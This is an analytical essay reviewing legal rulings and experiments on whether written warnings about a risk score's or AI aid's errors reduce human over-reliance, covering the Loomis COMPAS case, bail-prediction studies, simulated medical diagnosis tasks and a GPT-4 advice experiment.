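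Under the ruling, judges may consider the score when looking for low-risk offenders to keep out of prison, assessing whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and setting the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. A judge who uses the score must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

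The court had heard an argument for going further than warnings. David Thompson, a psychologist who testified for Loomis, said that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about prison, and that judges did not know whether it compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. He thought that showing judges the bar chart of risk scores misinformed them.

The court countered that judges need more information at sentencing because otherwise they fall back on intuition. It also expected judges to reject scores that did not fit the person. Wisconsin's corrections department predicts that its staff will disagree with the assessment in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the software does not capture, and the court wanted judges to use the same discretion. Finally, the court drew on the legal scholar Cecelia Klingele, who had written that people are likely to misuse these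 tools unless they fully understand their limits. It reasoned that the warnings would let judges give the score the right weight.

The court offered no evidence that a warning would change how much weight a judge gives a score. People who know a tool's limits may still misuse it. The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment knew their aid could be wrong, but on average they followed about four of its six wrong instructions.

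The court's account of how much weight a score should get is also unclear. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. If reliance means how far a decision moves towards the score, a judge who considers the score without relying on it makes the same decisions as one who never saw it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) similarly objects that a risk assessment can only improve sentences by influencing them, yet the court upheld Loomis's sentence because the score had supposedly not influenced it. One could answer that a score might legitimately tip a close case without dominating the others, but the warnings would then have to help judges decide how much it should count in a close case.

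Justice Abrahamson, another member of the court, would have required judges not only to read the warnings but also to explain on the record the tool's strengths and weaknesses and its relevance to the person they were sentencing. She also wrote that the court itself had little understanding of COMPAS. The court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief about the tool, and at the hearing the justices repeatedly asked both sides how it works and got few answers. A busy trial judge with a list of warnings is unlikely to understand it better than the justices did.

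### Five cautions without sizes

Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list the limits on its use. The court added five cautions about the score itself.

| Caution | Which way the judge should adjust the score |
|---|---|
| Northpointe does not disclose how the software weighs factors or calculates scores, because it considers them proprietary | Unknown |
| Scores come from group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk individual | Neither way |
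| Some studies question whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk | Down for minority defendants, by an unknown amount |
| The software compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating as populations change | Unknown |
| Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing | Neither way; it concerns what the score is for |

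A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* objected that the warnings do not indicate how serious these problems are, so judges are unlikely to become sceptical in any useful way. Suppose, for example, that 60 out of 100 people in the national sample with the same scores as a defendant reoffended. Without a Wisconsin study, the figure for Wisconsin could be 50 or 70, and the judge has no reason to prefer one to the other. The caution about group data also leaves the estimate at 60%, because that figure already reflects the uncertainty about which people with those scores will reoffend.

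A judge can at least infer from the caution about minority defendants that their scores may be too high, but not by how much. A judge who wants to act on it must decide whether to treat 60% as 58% or as 40%, which might lead to very different sentences. Conscientious judges could read the same warning and make very different corrections, or none. They would have to choose the size of the correction by intuition, which the score may be partly meant to replace.

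The court's opinion contains two points that are more useful than the warnings on its list, which omits both. The court cited a 2010 California study in which the general reoffending scale met the conventional standard for accuracy and the violence scale did not. A judge could therefore give the violence score less weight than the general one. The court also quoted the corrections department's explanation that someone who is young, unemployed, first arrested at an early age and unsuccessful on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. A judge can check the criminal record for this pattern within a minute, and a case-level caveat might read "high violence score, no violent offence on file".

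The limits on use are clearer than the cautions, but they may be just as hard to put into practice. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, praised the ruling to ProPublica as a sophisticated treatment of risk assessment, but said that a high score will still make someone much less likely to avoid prison or get the minimum sentence, other things being equal. The court lets judges count a low score in favour of an alternative to prison. A judge who grants that alternative to people with low scores and refuses it to similar people with high scores has let the score affect who goes to prison, even if she describes her decision differently.

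The European Union's AI Act also relies on informing the people who use a system, but requires more detail. Under Article 13, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that helps police assess someone's risk of reoffending, must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee such a system can understand its limits, override it and remain aware of automation bias. The instructions would supply some of the figures missing in Wisconsin, but they go to the organisation that uses the system, and neither article requires anyone to print the figures beside each score. Awareness of automation bias may help, but Skitka's training on it reduced students' errors without eliminating them. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026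 that an amendment had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### A test of one caution

Vaccaro and Waldo tested whether the caution about minority offenders changes how well people predict reoffending. They showed 225 online workers in the United States profiles of the same 40 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whose later records were public. Each profile gave the defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal history. Participants rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They earned one dollar, plus two more if more than 65% of their predictions were right.

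A third of the participants saw only the profiles and were right 54.2% of the time. Another third also saw each defendant's COMPAS score and were right 51.0% of the time. The last third saw the score with the caution below it and were right 53.5% of the time. Neither the score nor the caution made a statistically significant difference, with p-values of 0.146 and 0.149.

The experiment is too small to show that the caution has no effect. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, so participants who read the caution may have lost about a point of accuracy or gained almost six. A gain of six points would matter in this task, where people with the score did barely better than chance.

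Accuracy is also an indirect measure of whether people relied on the score less. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time. By the break-even condition, a caution attached to such a score improves accuracy only if it reduces how often people follow wrong scores by almost twice as much as it reduces how often they follow right ones. A caution that exactly met this condition could have changed many answers without changing accuracy. The participants' comments do suggest that the caution had little influence. When Vaccaro and Waldo asked how they had used the scores, some said they had ignored them, some had relied on them heavily, and others had used them as a starting point or a check, but none mentioned the caution.

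Overall accuracy can also hide the effect of this caution. A reader who takes it seriously should be slower to believe a high score for a Black defendant. She would then wrongly label fewer Black defendants as future offenders but wrongly clear more of those who do reoffend. These changes could cancel out in the overall figure, even though they matter a great deal to a court worried about unequal treatment. Participants also saw only one of the five cautions and none of the limits on use, so the result can't show whether Wisconsin's whole list works.

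The 51.0% is more surprising. Someone who copied COMPAS every time would have been right 14 points more often than the people who saw its scores and used their own judgement. If accuracy were the only aim, these participants should have followed the score more, but the caution encouraged them to follow it less. A court might accept lower accuracy in exchange for fairer errors, but it should make that trade-off explicit, and it has to measure the errors for each group.

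### The pull of a number already seen

In their second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo altered the COMPAS scores. Participants read identical criminal histories for the same 40 defendants, but one group saw each score lowered by three points and the other saw it raised by three, within a range of zero to ten. Participants' average risk rating was 3.88 in the group with lowered scores and 5.96 in the group with raised scores.

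Vaccaro and Waldo interpret this as anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, by Tversky and Kahneman in 1974, participants spun a wheel that the experimenters had fixed to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The average answer was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. The anchoring index, the usual measure of this effect, divides the difference between the two groups' estimates by the difference between the numbers they saw. Here it is 20 / 55, or about 36%.

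Vaccaro and Waldo report an average index of 57% for the COMPAS ratings, which looks too high. The ratings differed by 2.08 points, and the displayed scores differed by six except where they hit the end of the scale. If the original scores were spread evenly from one to ten, the average gap between the displayed scores would be 5.1 points and the index about 41%. That is still a strong influence, and it is close to the average weight of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found people give to advice of all kinds.

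The similarity matters because moving towards a risk score is not necessarily a mistake. Unlike the wheel's number, which had nothing to do with Africa, a COMPAS score contains some information, and the participants had no way of knowing that someone had altered theirs. Some of the 41% may be reasonable deference to software that was right more often than they were. If people follow the score because they believe it is accurate, a caveat that lowers this belief should reduce the score's influence. But if the number shifts their estimates regardless of what they believe about it, the caveat may change their opinion of the software without changing their estimates.

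Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms for anchoring, and a general caveat gives a judge little help against either. One is that people start from the number and adjust away from it, but stop too early. A warning may persuade a judge to adjust, but if she doesn't know how far off the score is, she still has to guess where to stop. The other is that a number brings to mind the evidence that fits it. If a defendant has twelve arrests, none for violence, a judge who sees a score of nine may notice the number of arrests, while one who sees a two may notice the lack of violence. Both facts are true, so they still support the judge's first impression after she reads that the score may be wrong.

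The classic experiments on forewarning used more direct warnings than Wisconsin's. Wilson and colleagues (1996) told participants that a number they had just considered could influence their answers, and found that it influenced them anyway. Epley and Gilovich (2005) found that warnings helped people adjust further from a starting point they had thought of themselves, such as a related date they already knew, but not from one that the experimenter supplied. A risk score is also a starting point that someone else supplies. These findings make it doubtful that five sentences about how a score was made will remove its influence once a judge has seen it, though they don't prove that no wording could work, since the experiments mostly used general-knowledge questions with little at stake.

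A more promising test would combine Vaccaro and Waldo's two experiments by showing participants either raised or lowered scores, with or without the caution. If the caution reduced reliance on the scores, the ratings of the raised-score and lowered-score groups would be closer together when it was shown. This would directly measure the caution's effect on reliance, which neither of their experiments did.

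### Stronger warnings and bail decisions

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) came much closer to testing what the court ordered. Its experiment built on an earlier one, which shows how people respond to this kind of advice without a legal warning.

For that experiment, described in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked online workers to judge 50 defendants, also from Broward County. Participants first predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers had trained the program on the same county's records because Northpointe does not reveal how COMPAS works. All participants read that the program's predictions were not always correct and that it was right for 68% of defendants.

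The program's advice changed participants' predictions only slightly, mostly toward expecting that the defendant would not reoffend. Participants did not follow the advice more when they were told after each case whether the defendant had reoffended, or when they were paid for correct predictions. They followed it more only when they were paid to follow it, an incentive that a court could hardly use.

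The accuracy statement in this experiment was misleading for the cases that participants saw. The 68% it gave was correct for the larger set of records, but the program did better on these 50 cases. It predicted that 18 of the 50 people would reoffend, whereas 24 did, and three quarters of its mistakes were people it had wrongly cleared. Those figures imply that it wrongly cleared nine people and wrongly flagged three, so it was right about 38 of the 50, or 76%. A reviewer who reads a correct overall figure may still misjudge the score's accuracy on her own cases. The lack of a Wisconsin study of COMPAS raises the same problem.

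*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* reports the 2021 experiment, for which Engel and Grgić-Hlača recruited 878 lay people in the United States who had served on juries. They again used 50 past cases with known outcomes, and asked participants to decide on bail and estimate how likely each defendant was to reoffend.

| What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Warnings that the Wisconsin court requires | Changed likelihood estimates and confidence, but not bail decisions |
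| Warnings in easily accessible language | Essentially the same |
| Added information that the predictions have low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| Court's warnings, with no decision before the prediction appeared | Bail decisions still unchanged |
| More defendants who had committed violent crimes, with predictions of general or violent crime | No change in the results |
| Feedback on outcomes and payment for correct answers | A small, weakly significant effect |
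| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth |

Participants evidently took in the warnings, because their estimates and confidence changed. One explanation for the unchanged decisions is that bail is a yes-or-no choice. Suppose that someone refuses bail whenever she thinks the risk is above 50%. If a warning lowers her estimate from 70% to 62%, she still refuses bail. The warning changes her decision only when her estimate was already near 50%. Engel and Grgić-Hlača also found that participants got no better at identifying who went on to reoffend.

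Clearer writing may not fix the problem. The court's cautions are abstract, and a reader might skip phrases about proprietary methods and cross-validation, but rewording them and adding that the predictions were not very accurate changed little. The overall accuracy figure partly answers the *Harvard Law Review* objection, because readers can see from it how often the score is wrong, though not in which cases.

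The result also does not depend on the two-step design, in which people may anchor on their own first answer. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača removed the first decision, the warnings still did not change bail decisions. This makes the finding more relevant to courts, where the judge usually has the score from the start.

Participants who saw graphical warnings followed the advice less, and their reliance fell more where the advice was better. The break-even condition therefore implies that such a warning would reduce accuracy for any score that is right in most cases. Participants also had feedback and a financial incentive to be right, which are usually recommended as remedies for careless reliance.

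The finding that a warning backfired deserves less confidence than the repeated finding that ordinary warnings left bail decisions unchanged. The effect was only "weakly significant", which normally means a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, until the researchers added graphics to a treatment that already combined two other measures. Testing many versions of a warning also makes it more likely that one will produce a significant result by chance. The result is still a reason not to assume that a larger or more alarming warning is the safe choice.

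### From lay participants to judges

None of these participants was a judge. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that judges differ in their experience of risk scores, the cases they see and the attitudes of their local courts, which could distort a comparison. Those differences would spoil a comparison between a county that uses warnings and one that does not, but they matter much less if researchers randomly choose which judges see the warnings, because experience and attitudes then balance out on average. The main obstacle to such a study is finding enough judges.

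*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) acknowledges that lay participants in such studies usually make predictions rather than decisions, but argues that the results can still reveal general patterns in how people work with scores. Anchoring is one pattern that seems to carry over to experts. In Northcraft and Neale's study, a house's asking price influenced estate agents' valuations about as strongly as business students', with anchoring indices of 41% and 48% respectively. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number chose five months on average, compared with eight months for those who rolled a high number.

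Warnings could matter more for judges setting prison terms than for participants making yes-or-no bail decisions. A change in estimated risk that is too small to reverse a bail decision might still shorten a prison term by a few months. Engel and Grgić-Hlača found this kind of change in their participants' estimates. The Wisconsin court forbids judges to use the score to set the length of a sentence, but a judge who has seen the score cannot be sure it didn't influence the length she chose.

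An online participant reads the warning alone and can forget it, but in court a defence lawyer can quote it to a judge who relies on the score. The lawyer can also ask why the report describes a man with no violent offences as a high risk for violence. The judge must then explain her other reasons on the record, where an appeal court can read them. The lawyer's role may be the best argument for Wisconsin's rule, but the experiments didn't test it. How much lawyers help depends on whether they understand the cautions well enough to use them, and the justices' experience of asking lawyers about COMPAS is not encouraging.

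Judges become used to the warnings and heed them less, because every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment carries much the same list. The court wanted the list updated as new studies appeared, which would help if the updates gave judges information they could act on.

There is evidence that words added to a score can influence judges. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* reports that adding recommendations changed judges' bail decisions in Kentucky even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Unlike Wisconsin's cautions, however, a recommendation tells the judge what to do with the score.

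Researchers could test the effect of written cautions in a trial with real judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which researchers randomly chose the bail hearings where a judge would see a risk score. The Loomis ruling requires cautions in presentence reports with a COMPAS assessment, so a similar trial could not leave them out, but it could add to them. Half the reports, chosen at random, could also state how much less accurate the violence scale is than the general one, or point out when someone with a high violence score has no violent offence on file. Researchers could then compare the sentences given in the two groups.

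## A warning before a simulated medical diagnosis

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with preregistered hypotheses and analyses. In two of the three, a sentence about the AI's mistakes reduced over-reliance while people were using the AI. This is some of the better evidence that a short caveat can work. However, the task was much easier than judging a defendant with a risk score, because participants could see the right answer in the picture, while a judge cannot check the score against what the defendant will do next year.

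### An aid that was always wrong about one kind of image

Participants played clinicians looking for an invented disease in invented tissue samples. Each sample was a picture of dark pink and light yellow cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. Some participants learned that mostly dark samples were positive, and others learned the reverse. The more common colour made up 80% of the cells in the easiest pictures and 60% in the hardest. Everyone practised on 12 pictures first and had to get at least five of the last six right.

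Participants then classified 60 samples, ten of each of six colour mixtures, with an AI's label of "positive" or "negative" above each picture. The label was always right for five of the mixtures and always wrong for the sixth, one of the two with a 60–40 split, so the AI was right 83% of the time. The mislabelled mixture never appeared among the first ten samples, because an early mistake might have discouraged people from relying on the AI.

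Finally, participants classified 25 samples without the aid. Five of these were split exactly in half and had no right answer.

Vicente and Matute did not ask participants for a decision before showing the label, so they could not count how often people switched. But in their earlier work, people who did this task without the aid had error rates of no more than 6%. If a much larger share of participants misclassify the samples that the aid gets wrong, the label is almost certainly the reason.

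### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

In the first experiment, 175 university students read a short description of the AI. One group also read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", and another read that 80% were correct. The third group saw no percentage.

| What students read | Errors on misjudged samples | Errors on all other samples | Errors on the misjudged mixture after the aid was switched off |
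|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 29% | 1.0% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 1.2% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 1.6% | 7% |

Students who read "20% wrong" followed wrong labels 16 percentage points less often than students who saw no figure, and rejected right ones only about half a point more often. Because the aid is right five times out of six, the figure reduces total errors only if the first difference is more than five times the second, which it easily was. Students who saw the figure misclassified about 2.1 of the 60 samples on average, compared with 3.4 for those who did not.

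Vicente and Matute expected the wording to matter because of attribute framing, the tendency to judge the same fact differently depending on whether its description is positive or negative. In a 1988 study by Levin and colleagues, for example, people rated a medical treatment as more effective when told it had a "50% success rate" than when told it had a "50% failure rate". In their abstract, Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the AI's risk of error reduced over-reliance more than emphasising its accuracy.

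The data do not establish that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct". Vicente and Matute divided the ten misjudged samples into an earlier and a later block of five. The only significant difference was in the later block, between students who read "20% wrong" and the control group, who read no figure (p = 0.022). The two wordings did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.997). "80% correct" may also have helped but missed the threshold for significance. Its p-value against the control group was 0.262 after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, but would have been about 0.015 without it. Judging by the spread of the results, the seven-point gap between the two wordings has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so "wrong" may be a much better word to use, or it may make no difference.

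Earlier studies, as Vicente and Matute describe them, disagree about whether it matters if people are told an aid's accuracy or its error rate. Lacson and colleagues (2005) found that the wording affected how people used an aid for spotting a particular letter among others. Kim and Song (2020, 2023) had an AI advise people on what they would need to survive in a desert. Participants who read either figure trusted the AI less and accepted its suggestions less often than those who read none, but which figure they read made no difference. The first experiment on tissue samples looks more like Kim and Song's result, since students with a figure did better than students without one and the choice of figure had no clear effect. Kim and Song's findings don't show whether lower acceptance was an improvement.

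Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, found no effect of wording in a driving simulator, even though participants read the text before every drive. Thirty people each made 16 trips in an automated car. The text said, for example, that the system had "a relatively high chance of driving task success" or "a relatively low chance of driving task failure". At a foggy junction, the car suggested braking or driving on, and participants had seven seconds to decide. In the three groups, the suggestions were right 100%, 75% and 50% of the time, and participants followed 100%, 76% and 52% of them, respectively.

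Participants could see whether a pedestrian was there and relied on that more than on the car. They made the right choice on 98% of trips, so there was almost no over-reliance for any wording to reduce. Trust was slightly higher after the negative wording, the opposite of what framing research would predict, but the difference was not significant. The experiment was small, with only ten people at each level of reliability.

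An organisation can still reasonably choose to print the error rate, because it contains the same information as the accuracy rate and may work better. But the organisation should not expect the wording alone to have much effect.

### A general caveat, tested twice

The second experiment replaced the percentages with a general caveat. All 198 participants, recruited online, read that AI systems for diagnosis "can help to reduce human error". Half also read that such systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third experiment repeated the design with 243 people and added a group that read the caveat but worked without the aid.

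| Experiment and group | Errors on misjudged samples with the aid on | Errors on the same mixture with the aid off |
|---|---|---|
| Second, false positives, no caveat | 35% | 31% |
| Second, false positives, caveat | 15% | 14% |
| Second, false negatives, no caveat | 24% | 24% |
| Second, false negatives, caveat | 19% | 13% |
| Third, no caveat | 35% | 24% |
| Third, caveat | 32% | 15% |
| Third, caveat, never had the aid | 4% | 6% |

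In the second experiment, the caveat reduced errors on samples the aid misjudged from about 30% to 17% (p = 0.005). It seems to have helped more when the aid's mistakes were false positives (healthy samples labelled as diseased), but the difference was not significant, and the third experiment showed no clear sign that the type of mistake mattered. If the difference is real, one possible reason is that people are already wary of missing a disease, so they need less warning about an aid that wrongly clears patients.

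The caveat had far less effect in the third experiment. Participants who read it made errors on 32% of the samples the aid misjudged, compared with 35% for those who did not, and the difference was not significant. Participants who worked without the aid were wrong on 4%. The caveat therefore removed about three of the 31 percentage points of error that the aid added.

The aid did help with the other closely balanced mixture, which it always labelled correctly. People working alone misclassified 13% of those samples, compared with 5% for people who had the aid and had read the caveat, and 3% for people who had the aid but had not read the caveat. This benefit was too small to offset the harm. Over all 60 samples, participants made about 3.8 errors with the aid and the caveat, 3.9 with the aid alone and 1.9 without the aid.

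The same warning reduced over-reliance in the second experiment but barely did so in the third, for no obvious reason. The difference may be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a reduction of 13 points in the second experiment, plus or minus about 10, and 3 points in the third, plus or minus about 12. Combining them gives a reduction of about 9 points, plus or minus 7, which suggests that the warning does help but leaves most of the over-reliance in place.

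### What participants knew about the aid

Most participants in the third experiment said they had noticed the AI's errors, whether or not they had read the caveat (about 85% of those who had and 81% of those who had not). Both groups estimated that roughly 20% of the labels were wrong, close to the true figure of 17%. They still followed about a third of the wrong labels.

Students in the first experiment showed a similar gap between belief and behaviour. Those who saw no figure gave the most accurate estimate of the error rate, 22%, but followed more wrong labels than the other groups. Those who read "20% wrong" estimated 27%, and those who read "80% correct" estimated 35%, although some in this last group may have entered the percentage of correct labels by mistake. The caveat therefore can't have worked mainly by correcting people's belief about the aid, which was about right without it.

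The warning may instead have kept people looking at the pictures. In the first experiment, students who hadn't read a figure followed more wrong labels in the later block than in the earlier one, while students who had read one stayed about as careful as at the start. A warning given before people get used to copying the labels could make that habit develop more slowly. The third experiment supports this explanation less, because errors rose from the earlier block to the later one even among people who had read the caveat.

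The averages also hide large differences between people. Among participants without the caveat in the third experiment, the average error rate was 35%, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. Some of them must have followed at least eight of the ten wrong labels, and many others probably followed few or none. A caveat could therefore reduce the average by getting a few people who would have copied the labels to check them, without affecting anyone else. An organisation would want to know whose behaviour changes, because if the people who copy the most wrong labels continue to do so, their cases remain at risk of error.

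Questionnaires would identify some of the copiers, but not reliably. People who followed more wrong labels tended to report following the AI's advice more, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.58 in the three experiments. They also expressed more trust in medical AI, but trust accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in participants' errors.

### Mistakes that outlast the aid

The aid continued to influence people's judgments after it was switched off. In the third experiment, people who had used it without a caveat then had to classify samples from the picture alone. They misclassified 24% of the samples of the mixture the aid had misjudged, compared with 6% for people who had never used the aid.

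Vicente and Matute found this effect in an earlier study, summarised in Healthcare in Europe's *To err is human, to forgive, divine*. People who worked with a biased AI that made a systematic error made the same type of error themselves, while people who worked alone did not. *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same transmission of bias in medical training. A case study by Kwong and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, suggests that it may also occur outside the laboratory. Clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions, and Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had worked out the model's criteria and adopted them without intending to.

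Participants who had read about the AI's errors repeated fewer of its mistakes once the aid was off. The reduction was 12 percentage points for the "20% wrong" caveat in the first experiment, and about 14 and 9 points for the general caveat in the second and third. Each figure is uncertain, and the group differences at this stage were not significant after correction in the first and third experiments. But these reductions were more consistent than those while the aid was on, which were 16, 13 and 3 points. The caveat may have protected participants' later judgement more reliably than their decisions while the aid was on.

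It is safer to conclude from the third experiment that the caveat probably removed part of the carry-over than that it removed all of it. Vicente and Matute interpret the result more strongly, pointing out that people who had used the aid with the caveat did not differ significantly from people who had never used it, whereas people without the caveat did. Yet the error rate with the caveat, 15%, is halfway between the rates of the other two groups. The p-value for the difference between that rate and the 6% error rate of people who worked alone is 0.485, but it is this high only because it is corrected for a large number of comparisons. Without the correction, it would be about 0.04.

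A caveat might help here by giving people another explanation for a label that contradicts the picture. Someone who assumes the AI is right may conclude that she has misunderstood what a positive sample looks like and go on to apply the wrong rule. If she expects mistakes, she can decide the AI is wrong and keep her own rule, though she may still follow the label while it is on the screen.

The caveat had no detectable effect on the samples split exactly in half. With no majority colour to go by, unbiased participants would on average classify half of these samples in the direction of the aid's earlier mistakes. In the first experiment, the share was 54% for students given no figure and 45% for students who had read "20% wrong". In the second, it was 66% without the caveat and 59% with it. Neither difference was significant, although the experiments could have missed a small effect. In the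 third experiment, people who had used the aid classified more of these samples in the direction of its mistakes than people who had not. Such borderline cases matter because people have no clear evidence to correct them and may rely on what they learned from the aid.

This means that if the insurer in the earlier example withdrew a faulty fraud score, its handlers would not immediately regain their independent judgement. It also complicates two-step measurements of reliance, because a reviewer who has worked with the software for months may already repeat some of the software's errors in the first decision.

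### Why people could act on the warning

Participants in these experiments had almost everything they needed to act on a caveat. They knew the rule, had practised it with feedback and could apply it well on their own. The evidence was below the label and they had to look at it anyway, so checking took almost no extra effort. The aid's mistakes followed a pattern that an attentive person could learn. Skitka's students could also see accurate gauges, but they had to keep a moving symbol on target at the same time.

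The task also made it unlikely that a warning would do harm. When a label was right, the picture showed the same answer, so someone who stopped trusting the aid would still usually agree with it. This is why the loss on correctly labelled samples was so small. Reviewers who cannot judge a case well by themselves lack this protection. People working alone got about 97% of the samples right and the aid got 83%, so the best advice would have been to ignore the aid almost completely.

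Vicente and Matute acknowledge that the task was so easy that readers might ask why anyone would use an AI for it. They answer that organisations also introduce AI to save time, reduce fatigue or employ fewer people, even where it is less accurate than people. People may also follow a label they doubt to avoid blame for contradicting it. These are good reasons to study easy tasks, but they are not evidence that the results apply to hard ones.

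In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) used a task in which checking takes more effort. Untrained participants searched mammograms (breast X-rays) for a mass. Software sometimes marked an image with a red box, which could surround the mass, miss it or appear when there was no mass. In the first of three experiments, 20 people read that the boxes had greatly helped others find cancers, and 20 read that the boxes were "likely to cause you to miss a cancer" if used incorrectly. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many masses they missed or how many false alarms they raised.

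In the second experiment, some participants read a much stronger warning, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them", where CAD stands for computer-aided detection. They missed fewer cancers than the comparison group when the CAD box was in the wrong place, and raised fewer false alarms when it marked a healthy image. When the box was right, both groups found about the same number of cancers. In the third experiment, only 10% of the images contained a cancer, instead of half. The warning again reduced false alarms, but not missed cancers.

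This looks like the selective effect a good caveat should have, but some of the difference may come from telling the comparison group to use the boxes rather than from warning the other group. The evidence that errors fell in the second experiment was also statistically weak by Kunar and Watson's own standards. In practice, a hospital that wanted its staff to ignore the boxes would turn them off instead of issuing a warning.

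The strong text did not make people search for longer. In the second experiment, people shown the strong text spent an average of 1.6 seconds on each image, although they had up to ten seconds. People encouraged to use the boxes spent 1.7 seconds. Those shown the strong text still made more mistakes when a box was wrong than when there was no box. In the third experiment, only 60 of the 305 boxes surrounded a cancer. With so many wrong boxes, relying on them less would be expected to prevent more errors than it caused, even if people did so indiscriminately.

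Warnings about an AI's mistakes do not always work. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues (2023) in which participants learned about the system's limitations and likely sources of error but still followed its wrong advice. Vicente and Matute could not identify which differences between the tasks explained the conflicting results. They also cite Gaba and colleagues (2024), who found that a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

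Professional training might help reviewers recognise a wrong score, but it does not guarantee that they will learn from it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute report two experiments in which practising physicians also struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions.

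## Stating how accurate the score is

Unlike a general caveat, an accuracy statement gives a number. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of stating this number when the adviser is poor, middling or good.

### Three advisers in a lie-detection task

The material came from *To Tell the Truth*, an American television game show of the 1950s. Three contestants claimed to be the same person, such as a mountaineer in the US Army. Only the real one had to answer questions truthfully. Participants read a sworn statement by the real person and a transcript of the questioning, then picked one of the three, so a random guess had a one-in-three chance of being right. A contestant who said California's Mount Whitney was 20,000 feet high, for example, was about 5,500 feet off and presumably an impostor.

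The researchers had the language model GPT-4 guess as well, and it was right on 56% of 132 transcripts. They then made three "advisers" by choosing which transcripts to show. GPT-4 had got one of the five transcripts right in the poor adviser's set, two in the middling adviser's and three in the good adviser's.

Each of the 545 online participants worked through one set of five transcripts. They guessed all five identities first, then saw the AI's guess beside their own and chose which to submit, with three dollars at stake on one transcript drawn at random. Half saw no information about the AI's accuracy. The others read how many of the five identities it had guessed correctly, as a count and a percentage. This accuracy statement was unusually good because it described the exact cases they were judging.

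| Adviser and condition | Right on first guess | Switched to the AI's guess | Right on final guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% accurate, not disclosed | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| 20% accurate, disclosed | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% accurate, not disclosed | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40% accurate, disclosed | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% accurate, not disclosed | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% accurate, disclosed | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

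Telling participants how accurate an adviser was made them switch to the poor and middling advisers' answers significantly less often, but had little effect on how often they switched to the good adviser's. With the good adviser, participants' accuracy rose about ten percentage points over their first guesses whether or not they were told.

It is less clear whether disclosure undid the harm done by the poor adviser. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that it did, because accuracy fell by 4.6 points among participants who didn't know the accuracy figure and by only 0.4 points among those who did. (Their text describes the second change as a small gain, but the rates in their table imply a small loss.) The difference between the two changes is significant (p = 0.028), yet both groups finished at about 25%. The uninformed group's accuracy fell further largely because it started higher, which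 was due to chance, since nobody had heard of the AI when making their first guesses. Because that group began with more right answers, it also had more to lose by switching. If the informed participants had lost as much per switch as the uninformed ones, their accuracy would have fallen by about 2.9 points, so switching less often explains less than half of the difference between the two groups' losses.

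Adjusting for the different starting points would probably put the benefit between zero and four points. The evidence is a little better for the middling adviser, where informed participants finished 6.5 points higher (p = 0.049), although they had also started two points higher. These tests appear to treat one person's five guesses as independent, which would make the p-values too small. Across all three advisers, disclosure reduced switching from 23.6% to 17.9% of guesses. Final accuracy rose from 37.1% to 38.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

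### Correcting a wrong expectation

Participants who received no figure thought on average that the AI had got 2.8 of the five transcripts right. Their estimates were almost the same for the poor adviser (2.7) and the good one (2.9), and they switched to each adviser's guesses about equally often. Apparently, they could not tell from the guesses which adviser they had. In Vicente and Matute's study, by contrast, people classifying tissue samples could see the aid's mistakes and estimated its error rate fairly well without help.

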